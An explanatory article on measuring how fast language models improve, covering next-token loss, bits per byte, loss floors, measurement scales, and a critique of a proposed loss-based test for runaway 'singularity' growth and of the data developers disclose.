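# Measuring how fast language models improve from training loss and benchmark results

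## Loss, benchmark scores and growth rates

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of writing well. They track progress mainly by the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. Developers and outside testers then try the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Newer models usually have lower losses and higher benchmark scores than older ones. It is harder to tell how fast models are improving, because the difference between two losses or two scores doesn't directly measure the difference in capability.

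Forecasters use a growth rate and models' present level to estimate when models might reach some other level. Some companies, including Anthropic, also set a rate of progress as a threshold in their safety policies, so the method of calculating the rate can determine whether a company has crossed it.

### Next-token loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats, while 0.9 gives 0.11 nats and 0.01 gives 4.61 nats. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of exactly one bit.

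The loss on a text is the average of the losses on its tokens. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9. The three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.11, and their average is 0.73 nats per token. Some researchers instead report the exponential of this average, called perplexity. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes perplexity as a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. In this example, perplexity is about 2.1, as if the model were choosing each time between roughly two equally likely tokens.

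Average loss per token is safe to compare only between models that share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows why, using untrained models. An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly over its vocabulary, so its loss is about the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A model with 256 possible tokens therefore has a lower loss (5.5 nats) than one with 50,000 (10.8 nats), although neither has learned anything.

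The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which gives bits per byte. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, uses the byte length of the original text because the tokenizer doesn't affect it. Schaeffer and Koyejo make a strong case that bits per byte is still not a fair comparison, though many researchers treat it as one. On English web text, untrained models get their lowest bits per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000, so some tokenizers start with an advantage. Changing the tokenizer between two releases can therefore cause a jump in the loss series that has nothing to do with learning.

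### Answer loss and percentage scores

Pretraining loss is averaged over ordinary text. Researchers can also calculate a model's loss on a benchmark by giving it the questions and averaging over only the text of the correct answers. A percentage score, or accuracy, is the share of questions the model gets right.

One of Schaeffer and Koyejo's examples shows the difference. It is a question from ARC-Easy, a school science benchmark, about which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system. The options are safety goggles, a breathing mask, rubber gloves and a lead apron. Under one standard method, the tester marks the item right if the model gives "breathing mask" a higher probability than any other option. In an invented comparison, three models each give almost no probability to the gloves or the apron.

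| Model | Probability of "breathing mask" | Probability of "safety goggles" | Loss on the correct answer | Item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.91 | wrong |
| B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 3.22 | wrong |
| C | 0.04 | 0.03 | 3.22 | right |

Between A and B, the answer loss improves but the score stays at zero. Between B and C, the score rises from zero to 100% at the same loss, because accuracy depends on how the correct answer compares with the wrong ones, and the answer loss doesn't measure that.

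Schaeffer and Koyejo generalize this. The loss on a correct answer is the sum of the losses from giving any of the listed options at all, choosing the right one among them, and spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on the choice. They also checked models that *TokEval* had trained with the same network design and documents but 85 different tokenizers. Lower bits per byte was only weakly associated with higher scores. The correlations on four benchmarks ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, while a dependable relation would give a value near −1.

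Those models used different tokenizers, so the result is a reason for caution when comparing answer loss across tokenizers, but it should not count against answer loss in general. When the tokenizer is fixed, answer loss has the advantage of fluctuating less than accuracy. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that bits per byte on the correct answers made a better development benchmark than the usual scores, particularly on hard tasks where small models do no better than chance. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that answer loss generally gave smoother trends than accuracy for models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

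### The loss floor

Zero loss is out of reach on ordinary text, because writers have choices and no reader can foresee all of them. The loss floor is the lowest loss any model could reach on the data. Excess loss is the loss minus the floor. In the notation of information theory,

expected loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the true probabilities.

The entropy is the lowest loss a predictor can reach, even if it knows the true probability of every next token. The divergence is the model's loss above that minimum, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

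Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, illustrate excess loss with an old puzzle sentence, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Any human reader knows who "they" are, so the lowest possible loss on that question is zero. A model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it excess. The best possible model has the same loss on a text that records the toss of a fair coin, but none of that loss is excess. Because the two cases can't be distinguished from the loss alone, Arora and Goyal insist that estimating the excess requires outside knowledge of how predictable the text is.

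The floor matters because most of a modern model's loss may consist of it. A well-known formula, fitted in 2022 to the Chinchilla models, puts the loss at

1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the floor, for that tokenizer and that training method only. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and raise its training data from 100 billion tokens to a trillion. The loss goes from 2.03 to 1.86, a fall of 8 percent. The excess goes from 0.42 to 0.25, a fall of 39 percent. Arora and Goyal argue that a model's mistakes on tasks follow the excess, so that a drop which looks tiny on the raw loss can go with a large change in behavior. That link is an assumption of their theory, which they motivate with examples like the one about the councilmen.

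Estimates of the floor are uncertain even with good recent data. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured public models on web text from August 2026. Qwen2.5-72B had a loss of 0.395 nats per byte, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best of them, had 0.334. They fitted one shared floor to five families of models and got 0.317, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. The range stops at 0.334 because the floor cannot be higher than the best loss any model had achieved. For the same measured losses, the excess over the floor shrank by 79 percent between the two models using the central estimate, but by only 46 percent using the lowest floor in the range.

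### Transforms and capability indices

Loss runs downward as models improve, and a measure of capability should run upward. A transform is an order-preserving function that turns a loss or a score into a capability number, so that a better result always gets a higher number. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, write it as

capability = g(reference loss − loss),

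where g can be any increasing function that the analyst fixes in advance. The reference loss is the starting loss from which improvement counts, and it sets the zero of the scale. In the simplest case g changes nothing. With a reference loss of 3.00, a model at 2.20 then has a capability of 0.80, and with a reference loss of 2.20 the same model has a capability of zero. A capability index is a single number per model that comes out of such a procedure, whether the input is one loss or results from dozens of benchmarks.

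Requiring g to be increasing fixes the ranking of the models but not the spacing between them, and a growth rate depends on that spacing.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale gives only order. Someone who can tell only that Tuesday was warmer than Monday, and Wednesday warmer than Tuesday, has an ordinal scale of temperature, and can apply any increasing function to its numbers without losing information. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, and you convert between them by multiplying by a constant and adding another. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true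 zero, so its numbers can only be multiplied by a constant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the common warning that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, even though 60 is twice 30. The ratio between these two temperatures is 1.63 in Fahrenheit (140 to 86) and 1.10 in kelvins. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on all three scales. A rise from 20 to 40 °C is twice a rise from 10 to 20 °C, and the same rises in Fahrenheit are 36 and 18 degrees.

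Loss measures prediction error on a ratio scale. Its zero is perfect prediction, and the scale is valid even though no model can reach zero on ordinary text, just as nobody can reach absolute zero in temperature. But loss is not a ratio scale of capability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss with human reaction time, which is also measured on a ratio scale, although a person who responds twice as fast is not twice as smart. Benchmark scores have the same problem. If one student gets six answers out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but hardly "50 percent better".

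So loss and benchmark scores alone give something close to an ordinal scale of capability, and any growth rate needs a further assumption about the spacing between levels. Stevens conceded that psychologists often got fruitful results by averaging ordinal numbers, but held that the averages are wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal. A growth rate for language models can likewise be useful if there is reason to think the intervals are roughly equal.

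### Absolute growth, relative growth and acceleration

Even when people agree on an index, "faster" progress is ambiguous. Absolute growth is the change in the index divided by the time it took, in points per year. Relative growth is that change as a percentage of the starting level. Acceleration is the change in the growth rate from one period to the next, using absolute growth unless otherwise specified.

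Absolute and relative growth can move in opposite directions. If an index stands at 40, 48 and 57 in successive years, it gains 8 points and then 9, so absolute growth is rising, while relative growth falls from 20 percent to just under 19. On an interval scale, the zero is arbitrary, so we can add 100 to every value. The gains are still 8 and 9, but the percentages become 5.7 and 6.1, so relative growth is now rising too. Percentages per year, and any claim of "exponential" progress, therefore need a ratio scale with a defensible zero, while absolute growth and its acceleration need only an interval scale.

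To see how these measures work on losses, suppose a developer releases one model a year and calculates each model's loss on the same text with the same tokenizer.

| Year | Loss (nats per token) | Gain over the previous year | Capability, with a reference loss of 2.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

On raw loss, the yearly gains are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07 nats, so progress appears to slow. The choice of reference loss doesn't affect those gains, but it greatly affects the percentage growth rates. With a reference loss of 2.20, the index starts at zero, so growth in the first year is undefined, and growth in the next two is 67 and 28 percent. With a reference loss of 3.00, the three rates are 19, 11 and 7 percent. Later sections put the same four losses on other scales, and on some of them the slowdown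 disappears or becomes an acceleration.

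## A proposed test for runaway growth built on loss differences

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, and some researchers worry that this feedback could lead to runaway growth in capability. In November 2025, Jafari and colleagues proposed a way to check for this with figures that developers already record. The analyst converts losses into a capability index, takes differences to get a growth rate, and tests whether that rate rises more than in proportion to capability. Runaway growth here means a finite-time singularity, in which the index goes to infinity by a particular date.

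The theorem behind the test is standard mathematics and holds with one correction. But the test requires an index with a meaningful zero and no upper limit, and the paper's loss-based indices have neither property.

### From losses to a growth rate

The simpler of the two indices is I = g(reference loss − loss), introduced earlier. Its growth rate is the change in I between two successive reports divided by the time between them. The reference loss cancels out of this rate when g is linear, but not when g is curved.

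With g left open, two analysts can get different growth rates from the same losses. To remove this freedom, Jafari and colleagues define a second, "canonical" index. For each benchmark in a fixed set, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of the loss divided by the loss floor. The index is minus the weighted sum of these logarithms, with weights that add up to 1, plus whatever constant makes it zero at a chosen reference date. After simplification, this is

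I = w₁ ln(R₁/L₁) + w₂ ln(R₂/L₂) + …,

where R is the loss on a benchmark at the reference date, L the current loss and w the weight. A rise of one unit means that the losses have fallen, on a weighted geometric average, to 37 percent of what they were. For the yearly series from the previous section (2.20, 2.05, 1.95, 1.88), treated as a single benchmark with a reference loss of 2.20, the index goes from 0 to 0.071, 0.121 and 0.157. The gains shrink each year, as they do on raw loss.

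### The feedback elasticity

The feedback elasticity, p, is the percentage change in the growth rate that goes with a one percent change in capability. Suppose growth follows a power of capability,

growth = a × I^p.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln(growth) = ln(a) + p × ln(I), which is a straight line with slope p. The analyst plots the logarithm of growth against the logarithm of capability, fits a line through the reports in a moving window, and uses its slope to estimate p. If p is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, growth is proportional to capability, so capability rises exponentially. If p is 2, doubling capability quadruples the growth rate.

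The null hypothesis is that p is at most 1. At the usual 5 percent level, the analyst rejects it when the estimate of p minus 1.64 standard errors is above 1. Differences between noisy losses are noisier than the losses themselves, so in practice the test requires more reports than most developers publish, a problem discussed in the next section.

The yearly series is far from rejection. With a linear g and a reference loss of 2.20, growth falls from 0.15 to 0.07 while capability rises from 0.15 to 0.32, and the slope between those two points is −1.0. With a reference loss of 3.00, the slope is −4.6. A linear g gives a negative p for any reference loss whenever growth falls from one report to the next.

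Jafari and colleagues did not run the test on real data. Their case studies are formulas for hypothetical policies, such as steadily adding computing power. The paper seems to have no published reply, although several teams have since worked on the same threshold.

### Why an elasticity above 1 leads to infinity

Write the power law as a differential equation, dI/dt = a × I^p, with p above 1 and a starting capability of I₀. Moving everything that contains I to one side and integrating from the start to time t gives

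I(t)^(1−p) = I₀^(1−p) − a(p − 1)t.

Because 1 − p is negative, the left side shrinks as capability grows, and it reaches zero only when capability is infinite. The right side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at

T = I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)).

If capability starts at 1 and a is 0.5 per year, the date is two years away when p is 2, four years away when p is 1.5 and twenty years away when p is 1.1. If p is exactly 1, capability grows exponentially and stays finite at every date.

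When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the example, the first takes a year, the next six months and the next three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes an early model of this kind by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In 1985, he imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers, and therefore their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the singularity comes after four years.

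Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted two thousand years of world population data with a curve in which p was 2. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recalls that this curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The paper, written a month before that date, notes that the population was still finite. As an illustration only, Li and colleagues also calculate a date for AI software, with p at 1.39. If software quality starts out growing at a rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, it reaches infinity in 16.7 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, it reaches infinity in 19 months, because growth speeds up during that doubling and so must start more slowly.

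The theorem in Jafari and colleagues is a little more general, because it requires growth of at least a × I^p only once capability is above some threshold. But their formula for the latest possible date is wrong for a system that starts below the threshold. With a = 1, p = 2, a starting capability of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, it gives a date one year in the past. The correct bound runs from the day the system reaches the threshold, and the theorem does not guarantee that it ever will.

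A value of p above 1 guarantees a singularity only if p stays above 1 by a fixed margin. Ord gives the example of growth equal to I × ln(I), where I is capability. Its elasticity is 1 + 1/ln(I), which is 1.14 when capability is 1,000 and 1.07 when it is a million. The elasticity never falls to 1, yet capability stays finite at every date, though it grows faster than any exponential. Jafari and colleagues include a margin in one of their formal results and in their formula for predicting the date, but their rolling test only checks whether p is above 1. Ord considers an elasticity above 1 over some range to be limited evidence for an explosion, because whether capability diverges depends on growth at all the levels it has not yet reached.

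The paper also derives ceilings on growth from electrical power, cooling and data bandwidth. If these ceilings stay finite, and growth otherwise rises at most in proportion to capability, the index can't become infinite in a finite time. A warning of runaway growth therefore requires an elasticity above 1 and evidence that no ceiling is yet limiting growth.

### How the reference loss changes the verdict

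In another invented series, four yearly reports give losses of 2.9, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.2. The gains are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so growth doubles every year. This example assumes that g is linear and pairs each gain with the capability at the end of that year, as the paper's notation implies. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses the slope between the first and last pairs, over which growth quadruples. With a reference loss of 3.00, capability also quadruples, from 0.2 to 0.8, so p is ln 4 / ln 4, or 1. With a reference loss of 3.10, capability only triples, from 0.3 to 0.9, so p is ln 4 / ln 3, or about 1.26.

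| Reference loss | Capability in the four reports (linear g) | p, linear g | p, canonical index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.90 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 2.95 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 3.00 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 3.10 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| 10.8 | 7.9, 8.0, 8.2, 8.6 | 19.2 | 9.5 |

The models and their losses are the same in every row, and only the reference loss changes. With a reference loss of 2.95, progress is slower than exponential. At 3.00 it is exponential, and at 3.10 the formula for T predicts infinite capability about 8.6 years after the last report. The reference losses in the extreme rows are also reasonable choices. A value of 2.90 measures improvement from the first model in the series, and 10.8 nats is roughly the loss of an untrained model with 50,000 possible tokens, which is arguably the most natural zero.

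A short calculation shows why this happens. Suppose an index I grows exponentially, so that its growth is proportional to I, and let J = I + b be the same index with a constant added. J grows by the same number of points per year as I. But a one percent rise in J is a rise in I of (I + b)/I percent, and growth goes up by that same percentage. So the elasticity measured on J is

p = (I + b)/I = 1 + b/I.

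If the elasticity on the original index is different, the shift multiplies it by the same factor, 1 + b/I. Raising the reference loss from 3.00 to 3.10 sets b to 0.10. The formula then gives 1.50 when I is 0.2 and 1.13 when I is 0.8, and the measured slope of 1.26 lies between them. Lowering the reference loss makes b negative and p less than 1.

Waiting for more reports doesn't remove the problem. For any positive b, p stays above 1 for as long as the exponential lasts, even though exponential growth never reaches a singularity. The statistical safeguards don't help much either, because the shift is not random error. A least-squares line through all three points at a reference loss of 3.10 also has a slope of 1.26, with an ordinary standard error of 0.05. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors leaves 1.18, so the analyst would reject the hypothesis of no runaway growth.

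### Benchmark weights and rescaled losses

Jafari and colleagues state the opposite in their first proposition, where they hold that p doesn't depend on the benchmark weights or on any order-preserving rescaling of the individual losses. They argue that the losses determine the canonical index up to multiplication by a constant and addition of another, and that fixing the reference date settles both constants. But this only ensures that analysts who adopt the same convention get the same p, which still depends on the convention, as the last column of the table shows. Adding a constant to the index changes p, although multiplying the index by a constant doesn't, since that shifts both logarithms by a fixed amount and leaves the slope unchanged.

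The claim that the weights make no difference is also wrong. Suppose the log loss ratio on a coding benchmark reaches 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4 in successive reports, while on a benchmark of factual knowledge it reaches 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With all the weight on coding, p is 1.13. With equal weights it is 1.07. With a fifth of the weight on coding it is 0.87, and with none it is zero, because knowledge improves by the same amount each time. An analyst who thinks coding matters most would report accelerating feedback, and one who cares mainly about knowledge would not. Jafari and colleagues sensibly recommend estimating p on two separate families of benchmarks and checking that the results agree, which would be pointless if the weights made no difference.

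One alternative to the linear g is the exponential of (reference loss − loss), which is the number of times lower a model's perplexity is than the perplexity at the reference loss. The choice of reference loss then no longer affects the elasticity, because it only multiplies the index by a constant. But switching from loss to perplexity raises the elasticity for the losses 2.9, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.2 from 1.00 to 3.07, even though loss and perplexity are both standard ways to report the same result.

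There is a general formula behind these cases. If J = h(I) for a smooth increasing function h, the elasticity on the new scale is

p_J = (p + I h″/h′) / (I h′/h),

where h′ and h″ are the first and second derivatives of h. For a power, h(I) = I^m with m positive, this reduces to 1 + (p − 1)/m. Squaring an index or taking its square root therefore moves p toward 1 or away from it, but never across it. Other functions can carry it across. On a logarithmic scale, an exponentially growing index becomes a straight line, and its elasticity drops from 1 to 0.

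### An index that cannot reach infinity

A further difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on the weights and the reference loss. The canonical definition contains a loss floor for each benchmark, which might suggest that the index measures how much excess loss remains. It doesn't. The floor enters once through the current loss and once, with the opposite sign, through the constant that sets the zero:

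−ln(loss/floor) + ln(reference loss/floor) = ln(reference loss/loss).

The floor drops out, so it doesn't affect any capability value, difference or estimate of p.

The floor still limits how high the index can go. No model can have a loss below the floor, so the index can't exceed the weighted sum of ln(reference loss/floor), which is 0.26 for a reference loss of 2.20 and a floor of 1.69. The last model in the yearly series is at 0.157, already 60 percent of that maximum. (The section on training compute covers how to fit a floor.)

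So the canonical index can't diverge. The theorem is valid, but its premise can't hold for this index, because growth of at least a × I^p at every level above some threshold requires an index with no upper limit. The simple index with a linear g is also limited, as it can never exceed the reference loss minus the floor. In the series with doubling gains, the next gain after a loss of 2.2 would be 0.8. That would bring the loss to 1.4, below a floor of 1.69, so the trend that predicts a "singularity" in 8.6 years can last at most one more year. The gain after that would be 1.6, for a loss of −0.2, which is impossible on any text.

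The ceiling also makes the reference-loss problem worse. The error b/I shrinks as the index grows, but the ceiling keeps the index too small for the error to become negligible. Moving the reference loss from 2.20 to 2.30 adds 0.044 to the canonical index, which is 17 percent of the original index's maximum value. If the original index grew exponentially, the shifted one would have an elasticity of at least 1.17 until the loss reached its floor.

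Jafari and colleagues also allow for a second kind of singularity, in which capability approaches a finite level while its growth rate becomes infinite. A bounded index could do this in principle, but finite differences would show it only if the time between reports also went to zero. With one report a year and a range of 0.26, measured growth can't exceed 0.26 a year. Ord finds the same obstacle in unbounded models of self-improvement. If each generation of AI needs some minimum time to build its successor, capability can't become infinite in finite time, however large the improvement per generation.

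An analyst could choose a function that does go to infinity at the floor, such as minus the logarithm of the excess loss. This index would depend on the floor, and its divergence would mean only that the model predicts that particular text as well as anything could. Ord compares such cases to mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability. It becomes infinite when a system's accuracy on a set of tasks reaches 100 percent, even if the system is otherwise unremarkable. He calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of scale.

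### What remains of the approach

A weaker version of the invariance claim is true. If one index goes to infinity on a certain date, so does any index made by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding another constant. Ord extends this to logarithms, since the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit whenever the quantity does. But he notes that it fails when the new scale maps an unlimited range onto a finite one. Whether an index diverges therefore depends much less on the choice of scale than whether its elasticity over a few reports is above 1. However, an analyst can estimate only the elasticity from a few reports.

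The elasticity makes sense on a scale with a real zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold of 1 but applies it instead to algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method needs half the compute, efficiency has doubled, and nobody has to choose a reference loss as the zero point. One simple version uses GPT-2's pretraining loss as the capability level. By the paper's figures, the training compute needed to reach that loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

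Capability is still in their model, but only as an intermediate step. Better algorithms raise capability, and more capable AI speeds up research on algorithms. The strength of this loop is the elasticity of research effort to capability multiplied by the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Changing the capability scale raises one of these and lowers the other by the same factor, so the product stays the same. Jafari and colleagues wanted this kind of invariance for p. The invariance holds only for acceleration in algorithmic efficiency. For acceleration in capability itself, Cunningham and colleagues need an extra term for how the response of capability to efficiency changes as efficiency rises, so the result again depends on the choice of scale.

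They also roughly estimate the strength of the loop, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, and the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5. The loop would then sustain its own acceleration if one more point on the index made research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude models had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the models gained 16 points. That is about 9 percent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also expect the return per point to be rising, so a return below 15 percent now is weak evidence that it will stay there over the next few years.

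This calculation needs evidence on how AI affects research, which a series of losses doesn't contain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also defines a capability index as a weighted sum of log ratios, but it uses the cost of completing fixed tasks to a fixed standard instead of the loss. In its model, a larger research budget makes capability grow faster without making the feedback any more self-amplifying, and feedback can become self-amplifying well before progress visibly speeds up. The paper concludes that the slope of a benchmark trend can't by itself distinguish the effect of a larger budget from self-amplifying feedback. The same holds for losses of 2.9, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.2, which a developer whose models contribute nothing to its research could produce by spending enough more on each training run.

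## Estimating growth from published training reports

To calculate a growth rate, an analyst needs at least two losses and their dates. Jafari and colleagues ask for every loss to be measured on the same held-out text, which no model in the series trained on, with the text preparation and the metric fixed and published. They also want figures for compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), data and energy. These help show whether a constraint such as electrical power was limiting growth, and whether a lower loss came from better methods or just a bigger training run, though they aren't used to calculate the growth rate itself.

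### What developers disclose

Most leading developers publish little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure about their flagship models. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute and energy used in the final training run. AI21 Labs had reported 6 × 10^23 operations and at least 570,000 kilowatt-hours in 2024, but gave neither figure in 2025. The average score fell from 58 to 41 in a year, but more than half of the items were new and others were stricter, so the drop may overstate the decline in disclosure. None of the 100 items covers training or validation loss, which the method requires.

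According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several of the most resource-intensive models without disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times, but outsiders can still estimate compute. The research group Epoch AI does this using information about the hardware, or about the model's design and training data. When it has neither, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. An estimate based on benchmark scores can't serve as independent evidence of how those scores rise with compute.

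A lab's total computing capacity is a poor substitute for figures on individual training runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its capacity over time as electrical power. That capacity was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. But most of a lab's research computing goes to experiments and other work, not to the final runs behind its released models, so a lab could triple its capacity without making its final runs any larger. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up roughly 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, or $500 million out of $5 billion.

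Loss is harder to reconstruct. Anyone with a model's weights can measure it, but in 2025 the most common form of release was access through the developer's servers. Users with that access can measure loss only if the developer returns the model's probabilities for text they supply. An analyst could instead estimate the loss from a scaling formula, but the estimate may be too rough for measuring growth. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted such a formula to their own models, which all had the same architecture and were tested on the same documents. For models that saw each piece of text once, the formula was typically off by about 4 percent of the measured loss. At a loss of 2, that is more than 0.08 nats, close to a year's gain in the invented series of yearly losses (2.20, 2.05, 1.95, 1.88).

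Fully open projects are the exception. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and training logs of its OLMo models, and the Marin project does the same for its experiments. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models on three bodies of text for a Marin study, *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, and released them all with logs. The results are good data on how loss depends on compute, but the largest compute budget was 10^20 operations, one six-thousandth of AI21's figure. The models also aren't a series over time, because the team trained them all for one study. Successive OLMo generations do have different dates, but each used a different data mix, so their logged losses don't form one series either.

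### Why two reported losses rarely match

Losses per token can't be compared directly between models with different tokenizers. A tokenizer that puts more text into each token makes each token harder to predict but leaves fewer of them. Suppose a developer reports a loss of 2.20 nats per token for one model and 2.30 for its successor. If the first model averages 4.0 bytes per token and the second 4.4, their losses are 0.79 and 0.75 bits per byte, so the newer model predicts text better despite its higher loss per token.

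That comparison still assumes both losses were measured on the same text. Developers often measure validation loss on a sample of their own training mix, and some mixes are easier to predict than others. Code, for example, usually has a lower loss than prose. The best available fix is to run both models on the same held-out text, in passages of the same length, and report the loss in bits per byte. This removes the difference in text and most of the effect of different tokenizers, but not the head start that Schaeffer and Koyejo found in untrained models.

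Measured growth on a given text depends partly on what each model was trained on. Held and colleagues tested their models on exam questions from different subjects. With one training corpus, raising compute from 10^18 to 10^20 operations cut the loss on science and technology questions from 2.45 to 1.56, and on humanities questions from 3.16 to about 1.61. For each tenfold increase in compute, the loss fell by 0.45 on science and technology and by 0.78 on the humanities, so the same models improved 1.7 times as fast on the humanities. At 10^20 operations, the gap between the two subjects was under 5 percent for models trained on a corpus rich in academic and legal writing, but 12 percent for models trained on filtered web pages. A developer that changes its data mix between releases can therefore speed up or slow down its models' measured growth on a given text.

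Contamination, the presence of test text in the training data, lowers the loss without making the model better in general. Outsiders can rarely rule it out, since none of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. Testing on text written after training avoids the problem.

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. This post-training often raises the model's loss on ordinary text while making it more useful. A fair series of losses should therefore use only base models, meaning models before post-training, though it will then miss whatever post-training adds.

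When loss is measured on a benchmark, the format of the questions affects how closely loss tracks compute. Held and colleagues found that compute explained 28 percent of the variation in loss when models answered with the letter of an option, and 68 percent when they continued the question with the answer itself.

### A growth rate from two public models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoid several of these problems by measuring every loss on the same recent web text, in nats per byte. Loss fell from 0.395 for Qwen2.5-72B to 0.334 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a gain of 0.061. If we take the two releases as a year and a half apart, the growth rate is 0.061/1.5, or 0.041 nats per byte per year. On the canonical index of Jafari and colleagues, the gain is ln(0.395/0.334), or 0.168, which is 0.11 per year.

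These rates are rough. Changing the gap between the dates by up to three months either way puts the first rate anywhere from 0.035 to 0.049. Using recent text makes contamination unlikely, but it probably puts the older model at a disadvantage, because its training data lacks names and events that appeared later. That would make growth look faster than it was. The models also come from different developers, so the difference between them reflects budget and data as well as progress over time. Estimating acceleration would require at least three models, because two give only one growth rate.

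### The error of a single difference

A growth rate calculated from two reports is a finite difference, and numerical analysts have long known that finite differences amplify noise. If each loss has an independent error of typical size s, the error of their difference is s × √2, because variances add. Dividing by the gap in time gives

error of the growth rate = s × √2 / gap.

If s is 0.02 nats, or 1 percent of a loss of 2, the error in the growth rate is 0.028 nats per year for reports a year apart. For reports three months apart, it is 0.113, which is larger than the growth rate of about 0.10 in the middle of the yearly series. If true growth were 0.10 and reports came out every three months, about 19 percent of the measured gains would be negative. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so those gains can't be used to estimate the feedback elasticity, and leaving them out makes growth look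 faster than it is.

Long gaps between reports, by contrast, give outdated estimates of current growth. The difference between two reports gives the average growth over the gap, which matches the growth rate around the middle of it, so the estimate is about half a gap out of date. In the yearly series, growth slows by about 0.04 nats per year each year, so an estimate from a one-year gap is about 0.02 nats per year higher than the latest rate.

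| Gap between reports | Random error (nats per year) | Error from being out of date (nats per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.113 | 0.005 |
| 1 year | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| 3 years | 0.009 | 0.060 |

The sum of the two errors is smallest for a gap of about 14 months. If s were 0.005, the best gap would be about 7 months. More precise losses therefore let an analyst compare releases that are closer together, but the best gap shrinks only with the square root of s.

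Estimates of acceleration are even noisier, because neighboring yearly gains share a loss measurement. If the year-1 loss is 0.02 too low, the first gain is 0.02 too high and the second is 0.02 too low, which looks like a slowdown of 0.04. The standard error of the change between neighboring gains is s × √6, or 0.049. The fall from 0.15 to 0.10 in the yearly series is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

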